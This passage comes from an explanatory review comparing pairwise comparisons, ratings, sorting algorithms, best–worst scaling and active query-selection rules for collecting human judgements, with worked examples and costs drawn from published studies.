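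Song and colleagues suggest that choosing the better translation without marking errors is harder to do consistently because annotators have to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities at once. Choosing also produced ties in 16% to 19% of cases, against about 7% when annotators marked errors one translation at a time. Its main advantage was cost, which the researchers estimated to be about a third lower than that of the standard one-at-a-time method. The two methods agreed on which system was better for nine of the ten pairs of translation systems.

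The comparison between formats isn't perfectly controlled. Annotators marked the single translations in 2023 for another project and did the side-by-side work in 2024, when they had more experience. The study also deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which makes the task more realistic but probably lowers agreement in every format.

### Lawyers judging long documents

The largest time saving per answer in expert work comes from *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience to judge AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or explaining a contract's change-of-control provisions. For each task, the researchers instructed the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) in six respects, including precision,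 completeness and depth of analysis.

The lawyers alternated between two methods from task to task. In one, they scored three answers using a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task, with points for each. In the other, they compared the three possible pairs of answers. Both methods required three judgements per task, so this study avoids the crowd study's uncertainty about the number of questions.

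The median comparison took 1.92 minutes and the median rubric score took 4.73. However, most of the rubrics had more than ten criteria, and one had 26, so scoring with them is much more work than giving a single mark from 1 to 5. The result shows that comparing can be faster than a detailed assessment, but not that it is faster than an ordinary rating.

Familiarity probably helped here too. Each of the three answers appears in two of the three pairs, so by the third pair the lawyer has already seen both answers. Some lawyers may also have skimmed. In half of the comparisons, one answer was longer than the other by about 600 words or more. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, 600 extra words alone would take two and a half minutes to read.

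#### Recovering the intended order

Yang and colleagues checked whether the lawyers' judgements matched the three intended levels of quality. They used two measures, which give rather different impressions:

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the better-quality answer won | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |

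On the first measure, lawyers comparing two answers preferred the one intended to be better in about two thirds of individual judgements. That answer received the higher rubric score only slightly more often than expected by chance.

The second measure describes the combined judgement of many lawyers. For each task, the researchers pooled the answers, ranked the three levels and calculated the correlation with the intended ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. Pooling works well for comparisons because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If each lawyer is correct two thirds of the time and the mistakes are independent, a majority of 15 lawyers will be correct about 91% of the time.

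Pooling the lawyers' rubric scores helps less if the rubric rewards the wrong things, because all the lawyers use the same rubric. When the researchers compared two levels on a single criterion, both answers earned the same number of points about three quarters of the time. A better rubric might have separated them. With only three levels to rank, swapping two neighbouring levels lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the correlation also exaggerates small differences.

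#### The effect of length

The better answers were also longer. In the original comparisons, a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have picked the one of higher intended quality 99.3% of the time. To test whether length had influenced the lawyers, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of them to judge 300 new pairs. Each pair contained an excellent answer the lawyer had seen before and a new answer that was longer but of lower quality.

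The lawyers had preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs. When the other answer was longer, they preferred it in only 43.7%. The researchers estimated the contribution of length with a simple model. Let L be the advantage that an answer gets from being longer, and Q the advantage of everything else about the excellent answer, both in percentage points:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

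Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. The original preference was 20.3 points above chance, so length accounts for about 66% of it in this model.

This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased towards long documents, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and risks, and rewriting the weaker answer at greater length may have improved it. The model assumes that being longer helps an excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. The remaining advantage is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

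Under the model, lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer 57% of the time if length had favoured neither answer. That is close to the 54% for rubric scores, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 57% comes from a smaller set of pairs, and lawyers didn't score the new, longer answers with the rubric. Length may have helped the better answers in rubric scoring too.

### Workload and what people preferred

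People don't necessarily prefer the faster format. When Wolfert and Kucherenko asked participants which method they liked better, 56% chose comparisons, which was not significantly different from an even split. Participants who rated first preferred comparisons, but those who compared first showed no reliable preference.

Clark and colleagues took their students' shorter decision times as a sign that comparisons required less mental effort. This is plausible for photographs, where the two formats also gave similar results. But the spelling task suggests that time is a poor measure of effort when people can guess.

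Shankar and colleagues used NASA-TLX to measure the workload of both formats in their kitchen study of ten adults with paralysis. Average effort and frustration scores were highest for the comparisons and lowest for the rating questionnaire, with free spoken or typed feedback in between. The researchers describe the questionnaire as a low burden and the comparisons as severely tiring.

The scores partly reflect the difference in length, since the questionnaire lasted about 4 minutes and the comparisons about 30. A fairer test would give people the same amount of time with each kind of question.

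### When the whole job costs more

Because n options form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, comparing every pair once can take longer than rating every option once, even if each comparison is quick. If a rating takes r seconds and a comparison takes c, comparing is cheaper overall only if

r / c > (n − 1) / 2

The web-page assessors took 2.2 times as long to rate a page as to compare two, so comparing every pair saves time only for sets of up to five pages. For a typical search with 12 pages, 66 comparisons would take about 190 seconds and 12 ratings about 76. The assessors could skip some pairs by marking pages as bad. They could probably have skipped many more, since their preferences among three pages fit a single order over 99% of the time.

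The number of pairs equals the number of options only when there are three options. The lawyers took about 2.5 times as long to score an answer as to compare two, so for them, too, comparing every pair is faster than scoring every answer only when there are five or fewer answers. At the same speeds, with ten answers per task, comparing every pair would take 86 minutes and scoring every answer would take 47.

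In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini (2016) asked 600 online workers to judge ten popular paintings in three ways: with one to five stars, with any positive whole number, and by comparing all 45 pairs. A comparison took about as long as a star rating, but there were four and a half times as many comparisons, so comparing took the longest overall. Choosing a number was the slowest per question, and many workers complained that they had to remember their earlier numbers to stay consistent.

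At the end, each worker saw the three rankings that their own answers had produced, without knowing which method had produced each, and said which best matched their preferences. The ranking from comparisons was the most popular, with 243 workers choosing it, against 107 for stars and 98 for free numbers. The rest chose no single winner. Workers tended to favour the ranking from the method they had used last, but the ranking from comparisons was the most popular whatever order they had used the methods in.

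The extra work produced a ranking that people found more accurate. But the comparison ranking also used more evidence, because each painting appeared in nine pairs and received only one star rating. The star ranking was also bound to contain ties, since there were ten paintings and only five possible scores. The experiment doesn't show whether workers would have been as happy with a ranking based on 45 ratings, or with one based on fewer comparisons.

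The kitchen study is the most extreme case. Its questionnaire took about 4 minutes, while nobody finished all 153 comparisons. Even if each video comparison had taken 10 seconds instead of 44, the full set would have taken more than 25 minutes.

Comparisons can still take less total work than ratings if nobody has to compare every pair. The 82 photographs of men used by Clark and colleagues form 3,321 pairs, but each student judged only 82 pairs, chosen at random, and the researchers combined everyone's answers. Strength scores based on comparisons by 28 students had a correlation of 0.41 with the men's measured grip strength, while ratings by all 56 students had a correlation of 0.40. One possible reason is that each comparison provides information about two men. The gain is uncertain because ratings by 28 students reached 0.37, and the difference between 0.37 and 0.41 is small for a set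 of 82 photographs. Combining answers this way also requires annotators to broadly agree, as people do about who looks strong but may not about how a robot should behave.

The table shows the time for one answer and the time for the whole job. Where researchers reported only the time per answer, the job time is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the time per answer by the number of answers.

| Study | One comparison | One rating | Whole job, comparing | Whole job, rating |
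|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carterette and colleagues, web pages | 2.87 s | 6.33 s | about 190 s for all pairs of 12 pages | about 76 s for 12 pages |
| Shah and colleagues, seven crowd tasks | unclear | varies by task | 31 to 251 s | 70 to 525 s |
| Yang and colleagues, legal answers | 1.92 min | 4.73 min with a rubric | about 6 min for three answers | about 14 min for three answers |
| Clark and colleagues, photographs, including viewing | 2.64 s | 3.00 s | about 216 s for 82 random pairs | about 246 s for 82 photographs |
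| Wolfert and Kucherenko, gesture clips | 25 s | about 15 s | about 250 s for ten pairs | about 310 s for two clips on each of ten pages |
| Checco and Demartini, paintings | similar to a star rating | similar to a comparison | longest, with 45 answers | shorter, with 10 star ratings |
| Shankar and colleagues, robot videos | about 44 s | not timed separately | nearly 2 hours for all 153 pairs | 4 min 10 s |

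## How many comparisons are needed to order a set of items

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items, but annotators rarely have to compare every pair. If an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, the system can infer that they prefer A to C. Preferences that follow this rule are called transitive, and sorting algorithms use the rule to order a set with far fewer comparisons.

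### Sorting by comparison

Suppose a system has already put 15 web pages in order and needs to add another. The new page could go in any of 16 positions. The system asks the annotator to compare the new page with the eighth page, and the answer rules out half of the positions. Comparing it with the middle page of the remaining group leaves four positions, the next comparison leaves two, and the next leaves one. This takes four comparisons instead of the 15 needed to compare the new page with every other page. Ordering 20 pages this way takes at most 69 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 190.

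No method can guarantee to do much better. Twenty pages have 20! possible orders (20 × 19 × 18 and so on down to 1), or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Each answer splits the orders that are still possible into two groups and rules out one of them. At best the groups are equal, so an answer halves the number of possible orders. Getting down to a single order therefore takes at least

log₂(20!) ≈ 61.1

comparisons, which means 62 in practice. For n items the floor is log₂(n!), which grows roughly in proportion to n log n, as Jamieson and Nowak explain in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011). Going from 20 items to 40 raises the number of pairs from 190 to 780, but raises the floor only from 62 to 160.

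### When sorting is faster than rating

If a rating takes r seconds and a comparison takes c, even a perfect sort is faster than rating every item once only if

r / c > log₂(n!) / n

The search assessors studied by Carterette and colleagues had median times of 6.33 seconds per rating and 2.87 seconds per comparison, which gives these totals:

| Items | All pairs | Fewest comparisons for a full order | Time for those comparisons | Time for one rating per item |
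|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 20 s | 32 s |
| 10 | 45 | 22 | 63 s | 63 s |
| 20 | 190 | 62 | 178 s | 127 s |
| 50 | 1,225 | 215 | 617 s | 317 s |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 | 1,507 s | 633 s |

Sorting ten items by comparison takes about as much annotator effort as rating each item once. For larger sets, sorting takes more effort than rating, and the gap widens as the set grows. Sorting still takes less effort than comparing every pair, which matches the effort of rating at only five items.

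Ten is slightly generous, because simple sorting methods need slightly more comparisons than the minimum. Inserting pages one at a time can take 25 comparisons, or 72 seconds, for ten pages, and breaks even at eight pages.

The calculation also assumes that annotators don't have to reread anything, but a sort may bring back a page they saw several minutes ago. If each comparison takes 3.89 seconds, as it did for the search assessors when a page was new, the break-even point falls to five items. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, comparisons weren't significantly faster than ratings, probably because annotators had about twice as much to read. If a comparison takes as long as a rating, sorting even four items takes longer than rating them.

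The calculation also leaves out other factors that favour comparisons. One rating per item may be too noisy to use. If each item needs two ratings and the comparisons need no repetition, the break-even rises from 10 items to 54. But comparisons are noisy too, and repeating them would lower the break-even again. A sort also produces a full order, without the ties that ratings leave.

Many systems only need the best item. Every other item has to lose at least once, so finding the best of n items takes n − 1 comparisons. For ten pages, that is nine comparisons and about 26 seconds, less than half the time for ten ratings. For any number of items, finding the best one by comparing is faster than rating them all whenever a single comparison is faster than a single rating.

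In the paintings experiment, a comparison took about as long as a star rating. Checco and Demartini estimated that a method needing about n log n comparisons would take about as long as the other formats. But fully sorting ten paintings takes at least 22 comparisons, so it would probably still have taken about twice as long as rating them.

### Sorting with real annotators

Sorting depends on people giving nearly transitive answers. When the assessors studied by Carterette and colleagues preferred one page to a second and the second to a third, they also preferred the first to the third over 99% of the time, and no individual fell below 98%. With random answers, the rate would have been 50%. The interface may have helped, since assessors compared one page with many others in a row. People can also be consistent and still disagree with each other, so a sort can recover one person's order without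 recovering anyone else's.

In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (Jang, Chang and colleagues, 2022), two technicians ordered 50 brain scans by how badly the patient's movement had blurred them. They did this once by comparing all 1,225 pairs and once with a sorting algorithm that chose each pair based on the previous answers. The sort took 206 comparisons for one technician and 211 for the other. Both are slightly below the floor of 215 for a strict order, which is possible because the technicians could answer "no difference".

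The sort saved proportionally less time than comparisons. It used about a sixth as many comparisons as the full set, but took 10.63 minutes, compared with 25.10 for the full set. The more experienced technician spent 3.17 seconds on each comparison in the sort and 1.23 seconds when comparing every pair. Jang and colleagues suggest that the prospect of 1,225 comparisons made the technicians hurry. The sort's comparisons may also have taken longer because fewer of them were easy, since a sort soon stops comparing the clearest scans with the most blurred ones.

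The two technicians' rankings agreed slightly better after sorting than after comparing every pair, with a reliability of 0.77 against 0.71. With only two people, this is weak evidence that sorting improves agreement, but there is no sign that skipping five sixths of the pairs did any harm. Sorting also saved more comparisons on larger sets. One technician needed 105 comparisons instead of 435 for 30 scans, and 310 instead of 2,415 for 70.

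### When a partial or approximate order is enough

The search assessors rated about a fifth of pages as Bad. Since a system can assume that every other page beats a bad one, each click on the "Bad" button replaced many comparisons. For searches with 15 pages, Carterette and colleagues found that this reduced the number of judgements from 105 to about 40, compared with about 59 for n log₂ n. Part of the reduction comes from not ordering the bad pages among themselves, which isn't needed to evaluate a search engine.

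The researchers saved even more by stopping early. They wanted to find out which of two search engines ranked the pages better. If both engines put page A above page B, the assessor's preference between A and B can't favour either engine, so the system can skip the pair. It asks about the pairs most likely to separate the engines, and stops once the remaining answers couldn't change the winner. This took about n comparisons on average, so a typical search with 12 pages would need about 34 seconds of comparing, against 76 seconds for 12 ratings. The same approach saved only one or two ratings per search.

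Another option is to accept an order that is nearly right. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* tested this on sets of 50 paintings, using an AI model in place of the human experts. Scores based on 612 of the 1,225 pairs had an average rank correlation of 0.986 with scores based on all of them. That is still about three times as many comparisons as the brain-scan sort used, and an AI model may answer more consistently than a person. But the researchers could choose the 612 pairs in advance, whereas each new pair in a sort depends on the previous answers.

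### When some answers are wrong

Sorting saves comparisons by inferring some results from others, so a single mistake can affect many pairs. If an annotator wrongly says that a new page is worse than the middle one, the page goes into the wrong half of the list, and later answers can't move it back.

The simplest remedy is to repeat each question and go with the majority. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) considers a model in which every answer has the same chance p of being wrong, and repeating a question gives a fresh, independent answer. Asking each question about log n times brings the total to the order of n log² n, but more careful algorithms stay within the order of n log n. For large sets, any reliable method needs at least about

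n log₂ n / (1 − h(p)), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The minimum number of comparisons is 1.9 times as high when 10% of answers are wrong as when none are, and 5.3 times as high when 25% are wrong.

This model suits a crowd better than an individual, who may give the same wrong answer every time. It also makes every pair equally difficult, although people make more mistakes on near ties.

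Maystre and Grossglauser (2017), in *Just Sort It!*, used the more realistic Bradley–Terry model to study a common sorting algorithm called Quicksort. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks one item at random.
2. The annotator compares every other item with it, which divides the set into better and worse items.
3. The algorithm repeats the process within each group until every group has at most one item.

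Quicksort never compares the same pair twice, and it always finishes, however many mistakes the annotator makes. In one of the paper's simulations, neighbouring items differ in utility by about 0.2, so the annotator picks the better of two neighbours about 55% of the time and the better of two items ten places apart about 88% of the time. Most mistakes therefore involve items that belong close together, and the researchers proved that these mistakes have a limited effect on the order. After one sort, the average item is out of place by an amount that depends on the noise but doesn't grow with the size of the set. This result assumes that utilities are spread fairly evenly. If many items are almost equal, finding their exact order can take a very large number of comparisons.

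For a more accurate order, Maystre and Grossglauser recommend sorting the items repeatedly until the budget runs out. They then discard the sorted lists and fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers. They tested this on the recorded preferences of 5,000 people for 100 kinds of sushi. One sort took just under 1,000 comparisons, out of 4,950 possible pairs. After the first sort, repeated sorting was as accurate as methods that calculate which pair would be most informative. Those methods needed several hours of computing to choose 10,000 pairs, while sorting needed a fraction of a second. In a larger test with 6,120 animated images and simulated answers, a similar algorithm, Mergesort, matched the accuracy of randomly chosen pairs with about half as many comparisons.

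The Bradley–Terry model still assumes that a true order exists. Ailon (2012), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, makes no such assumption. The annotator must always choose one of the two items and must have a fixed answer for each pair, but the answers can contain any number of cycles. No order may then agree with all of them, so the goal is to contradict as few as possible. Ailon's algorithm needs at most on the order of

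ε⁻⁶ × n × log⁵ n

comparisons to come within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible order. If the best order contradicts 100 of the annotator's answers, and ε is 0.1, the algorithm leads to one that contradicts at most 110. Finding that order from the answers is a hard computing problem in itself, though it costs the annotator nothing.

The bound shows that the number of comparisons needn't grow with the square of the number of items, even when people are inconsistent. But it is too large to be a practical estimate, because with ε at 0.1 the first factor alone is a million, and 1,000 items form fewer than half a million pairs. Quicksort has a weaker guarantee but uses far fewer comparisons, about n log n. On average, its order contradicts at most three times as many answers as the best order does.

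### Using what is known about the items

The lower bound of log₂(n!) comparisons applies when any order is possible. Information about the items can often rule out most orders before the first comparison.

Suppose a user has an ideal speed for a robot and prefers speeds closer to it. If the user prefers 0.4 metres per second to 0.8, their ideal must be below the midpoint, 0.6. Every pair of speeds has a midpoint, so 20 speeds have up to 190 midpoints, which divide the scale into up to 191 intervals. Each interval corresponds to one order of the 20 speeds. Eight comparisons are enough to find the interval that contains the user's ideal, and therefore the user's order, because each comparison can halve the number of intervals that remain.

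Jamieson and Nowak extended this argument to items described by d features. With two features, such as speed and clearance, the midpoints become lines across a plane. For 20 items, these lines create up to 17,006 regions, each with its own order, so the lower bound is 15 comparisons instead of 62. In general, the number of possible orders grows like n²ᵈ, and the lower bound is about 2d log₂ n.

Their algorithm adds items one at a time, in random order, and asks about a pair only if the earlier answers leave it undecided. As the region containing the user's ideal point shrinks, fewer of the new lines cross it, so the algorithm can infer most answers. On average, it needs on the order of d log n comparisons. In simulations with 100 items, it never needed more than twice the lower bound. Choosing pairs at random takes many more comparisons, because only a few lines form the boundary of the correct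 region, and a random selection will probably miss some of them unless it includes almost every pair.

Jamieson and Nowak compare the process to an eye test. An optician can find a good prescription among millions by asking a few times which lens is better, because the optician knows how the lenses relate to one another.

The result needs three assumptions:

- The system knows every item's position on all the features that matter.
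- The user's answers all fit a single ideal point.
- All the possible orders are about equally likely. Some unlucky arrangements need at least n − 1 comparisons, even with two features.

The saving shrinks when these assumptions hold only roughly. Jamieson and Nowak tested a version of the algorithm that tolerates mistakes on 100 sounds, using people's judgements of how similar the sounds were. It checks whether A beats B by comparing both with other sounds that might lie between them, rather than by repeating the question, since the same person may make the same mistake again. With two features, the algorithm asked about 14.5% of the pairs. This came to roughly 700 questions, more than the 525 that an ideal sorting method would need for 100 items with perfect answers and no features. The resulting orders contradicted 31% of people's judgements, compared with 23% for the best two-feature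 description based on all the data.

Missing features can also limit accuracy, however many comparisons are collected. In *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample*, Bergström, Carlsson and colleagues (2024) ordered 6,072 photographs of actors by perceived age. A model that used only features extracted from the photographs improved quickly, then stopped improving. A model that also included a separate adjustment for each photograph improved just as quickly at first and kept improving. The features provided a rough order, and comparisons involving each photograph corrected the errors that remained.

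### Choosing the best and worst of four

A system can also reduce the number of questions by collecting more information with each one. In best–worst scaling, the annotator sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. One answer gives the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

A beating D follows from the other four pairs, so four comparisons are enough to establish all five. Finding the best and worst of any four items takes four ordinary comparisons: one within each of two pairs, one between the winners and one between the losers. A best–worst answer therefore saves effort only if it takes less than about four times as long as a comparison.

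Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best–worst scaling with ratings. Online workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. They either rated each term on a nine-point scale or chose the most positive and most negative of four terms. A term's best–worst score was the percentage of times workers chose it as most positive minus the percentage of times they chose it as most negative.

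To measure reliability, the researchers split the answers into two random halves, calculated scores from each half and measured the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation was 0.95 with ten ratings per term in each half, and best–worst scaling matched that with three answers per term. The difference was greatest for positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. Researchers often use 1.5 to 2 sets of four per item, but one set per item worked about as well if more people judged each set.

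Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted choosing among four terms and rating one term as one answer each, and didn't measure the effort either took. Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence about effort in *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*, in which four linguists looked for bias in messages praising colleagues at work. The linguists took about 25 seconds to assign a sentence to categories of bias, and reported taking about 60 seconds to choose the most and least biased of four sentences. For 107 sentences, labeling took about 45 minutes and the best–worst task took about three and a half hours.

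If those times also applied to the sentiment study, three best–worst answers per term would take 180 seconds and ten ratings would take 250. Best–worst scaling would then need 70% fewer answers but only 28% less time for the same reliability. This estimate is rough because single words are much quicker to read than sentences, and assigning categories isn't the same as rating.

Han and colleagues combined best–worst choices with a method like Quicksort. The annotator picks the best and worst items from a set of four, then keeps those two fixed and judges them alongside two new items at a time. This divides the collection into a high, a middle and a low group. Repeating the process within each group gives 9 groups, then 27, then 81, but annotators must go through the whole collection again in every round, so the researchers preferred a slider, which gave similar results in a single pass.

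Asking annotators to order larger sets may reduce the number of answers further. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, simulated ranking 1,000 texts by how biased they were. Ordering lists of ten texts, with each text appearing in three lists, gave a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true order. Ordinary pairwise comparisons needed 12,000 answers to reach 0.92. Dropping the texts at both extremes after a few rounds reduced that to 4,759 answers, with a correlation of 0.89.

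The researchers counted each list of ten as five comparisons, for a total of 1,500. That may be reasonable for a language model, where the work depends on the amount of text, but a person needs at least 22 comparisons to put ten texts in order. At that rate, the 300 lists would equal 6,600 comparisons, and the saving would be a little under half instead of almost 90%.

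## How a system chooses the most informative comparison

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm saves questions by skipping pairs that earlier answers have already settled. When people make mistakes, earlier answers never fully settle a pair, so the system needs a measure of how much it can expect to learn from each comparison. The common measures all give low scores to questions with predictable answers, but only some give their highest scores to questions the annotator can't answer reliably.

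### Updating the probabilities after each answer

In the robot example, utility depends on seconds saved and metres of clearance. Suppose a metre of clearance is worth 2, 5 or 8 seconds to the user, and the system starts by giving each value a probability of one third. These probabilities are the system's belief about the weights.

The user first chooses between saving four seconds (option A) and an extra metre of clearance (option B). If each second is worth half a unit of utility and a metre is worth v seconds, then u(B) − u(A) = 0.5 × (v − 4), and the Bradley–Terry model turns this difference into the chance of picking B. After the answer, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

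P(weights | answer) = P(answer | weights) × P(weights) / P(answer)

Suppose the user picks B, and in a second comparison gives up a metre of clearance to save eight seconds.

| Value of a metre | Probability at the start | Chance of picking B | Probability after that answer | Chance of giving up a metre for 8 s | Probability after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
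| 5 s | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| 8 s | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

After the first answer, strict elimination would have ruled out the value of 2 seconds. Bayes' rule leaves it a probability of 0.21, because the user may have made a mistake.

Real weights vary continuously, and there are usually several of them, so a system can't list every possibility. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) instead represents the belief with 100 sets of weights, sampled so that more probable weights appear more often. To predict an answer, the system averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the samples.

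In practice, the system picks the best next question each time. Planning the whole series in advance would be ideal, but there are far too many possible series to consider.

### Asking what the system can't predict

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict, meaning the pair in which each item's predicted chance of being chosen is closest to 50%.

Volume removal starts from a geometric picture. If people never made mistakes, each answer would cut away part of the space of possible weights, and the best question would remove half of it whatever the answer. With noisy answers, the cut becomes gradual. The system multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance of the answer it received, and the total that disappears is the volume removed. If p is the predicted chance of choosing A, then choosing A removes 1 − p and choosing B removes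 p. The expected removal is

p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

This depends only on p and is largest at p = 0.5. For questions with two options, volume removal therefore ranks pairs in the same order as uncertainty sampling.

They also share a weakness. A prediction can be close to 50% because the system doesn't know what the user wants, or because the user has no preference between the options. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about a user, H1 and H2, and three possible questions:

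| Question | Chance of choosing A under H1 | Chance of choosing A under H2 | Predicted chance | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Revealing | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| Foregone | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.095 | 0 bits |

Volume removal gives the toss-up and the revealing question the same score, even though an answer to the toss-up provides no information about which hypothesis is true. That answer removes half the volume by halving the probability of both hypotheses, but dividing by the total restores their original probabilities.

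In fact, no question scores higher than one that offers the same option twice. For any pair,

2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)²

so the score can never exceed 1/2. Two identical options have equal utility whatever the weights are, which makes p exactly 1/2 and gives the maximum score. Bıyık and colleagues proved the same for any number of options, where the maximum is 1 − 1/K for K options.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier robotics studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding the pair of robot movements with the highest score. The programs usually stopped at a pair that scored better than similar pairs but wasn't the best overall, so they missed the useless question, which had the highest score.

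### Information gain

Information gain corrects this by subtracting the part of the uncertainty that comes from the annotator:

information gain = H(answer) − expected H(answer | weights)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. When one of two possible answers has probability p, H is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.29 bits at 95%. The first H measures how uncertain the system's prediction of the answer is. The second measures how uncertain that prediction would still be if the weights were known, averaged over the weights the system treats as possible.

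For the toss-up question, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. For the revealing question, the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. For the foregone question, both terms are 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0. Two identical options also have a gain of 0, the lowest possible value.

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal favours questions that split this range in half, so it may produce a question comparing 4.9 with 5.1, which look the same to the user. It gives a comparison of 2 with 8 the same score, because that splits the range at the same midpoint. Suppose the user's ideal speed is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, and utility falls by one unit for each metre per second away from the ideal. Comparing 2 with 8 then has an information gain of about 0.76 bits, while comparing 4.9 with 5.1 has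 a gain of less than 0.01 bits.

The formula above gives the expected drop in entropy about the weights. Calculating that drop directly would be much slower, because the system would have to work out a new belief for each possible answer to each possible question. The formula needs only the current samples and takes about as much computing as volume removal.

However cleverly a system chooses, a choice between two options can't provide more than one bit. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, used this to prove a limit on any selection rule. Their model places items and the user's ideal point in a space with d dimensions. After i answers, the average squared error of the estimated ideal point is at least

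d × 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe)

if the point was equally likely to be anywhere in a cube with sides of length 1. Making this minimum error ten times smaller takes about 1.7 more answers per dimension, or 7 answers for four dimensions and 17 for ten. Describing options in more detail therefore has a price in questions, even with the best possible selection.

### D-optimal design

Statisticians who plan experiments developed another approach, D-optimal design. It approximates the belief about the weights with a bell curve in several dimensions and picks the comparison that should shrink the curve's volume the most. Let x be the difference between the two options' features, Σ the covariance matrix (which records how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related), and p the chance of choosing A according to the best current estimate of the weights. The Stanford course slides derive the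 score

log(1 + p(1 − p) × xᵀΣx)

The term xᵀΣx is the variance of the predicted difference in utility. It is large when the plausible weights give very different values for how much better one option is, and zero when the options are identical. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the best estimate is a tie. A pair therefore scores high when it looks evenly matched on average but different plausible users would judge it very differently, like the revealing question in the table.

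The rule also spreads questions over the features. Suppose the weight for speed has a variance of 4, the weight for clearance has a variance of 1, and every question changes one feature by one unit and looks like a tie. A question about speed scores log(1 + 0.25 × 4) = 0.69, and one about clearance scores 0.22. After one answer about speed, the variance of its weight falls to 2, and another speed question scores 0.41. After three answers about speed, the variance is 1, and both kinds of question score 0.22.

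Two related rules measure the remaining uncertainty differently. A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the weights, and E-optimal design reduces the uncertainty in the direction where it is greatest.

When the belief is actually bell-shaped, half the D-optimal score approximates the information gain. The approximation fails for pairs that differ enormously, because the score has no upper limit while a real answer provides at most one bit. With p = 0.5 and a variance of 100 in the predicted difference, half the score is 2.3 bits. A system that compares scores this high may overrate such pairs.

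### How much faster do these rules learn?

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain in four simulated tasks: controlling a simple mathematical system, driving a car near another vehicle, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. For each task, they simulated 100 users with random weights and scored each estimate by how closely its direction matched that of the true weights. Estimates improved faster with information gain in all four tasks, whether or not users could answer "about equal". Users also gave far fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, and slightly fewer than with random questions.

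These simulated users answered according to the same choice model that the selection rules assumed, which is the best case for information gain. The researchers also had 15 people each answer 15 questions chosen by each rule in the driving and tossing tasks. Participants then saw one movement based on the weights learned from each set of answers, and on average they preferred the one from information gain. They also found the information gain questions easier to answer.

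Canal and colleagues tested ways of choosing questions on a map of 10,000 foods, built from 958,479 judgements of which foods are similar. With simulated users and 80 questions, choosing pairs by information gain located the user's ideal point much more accurately than choosing them at random. But random pairs did better than two existing methods of active selection, including a version of Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm. Neither method accounted for noise when choosing questions, and both estimated the ideal point in simpler ways. The way a system estimates the ideal point from the answers can matter as much as its choice of questions.

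Picking one question at a time could miss a better series. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this loss is limited when the system picks each question from a finite set for its information gain. A series picked this way provides at least 95% as much information as the best possible series a third as long. This guarantee is loose, and Canal and colleagues consider tighter ones generally difficult to obtain.

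#### What random questions can't reveal

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows a more basic difference between choosing questions and receiving them from outside. Suppose users give every feature a weight of zero or more, and one option in every pair is better in all respects, such as a robot that is both faster and more careful. Every user then gives the same answers, so the system learns nothing about the weights from even a million error-free answers. It could still predict the answers to more questions of the same kind, and would fail only when it had to make a trade-off.

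A system that constructs its own questions can instead find the weights by binary search, halving the range for one weight at a time. With m weights and a permitted error of ε, it needs on the order of m × log(√m / ε) answers if every answer is correct. Five weights with a total error of 0.01 would take about 30 answers.

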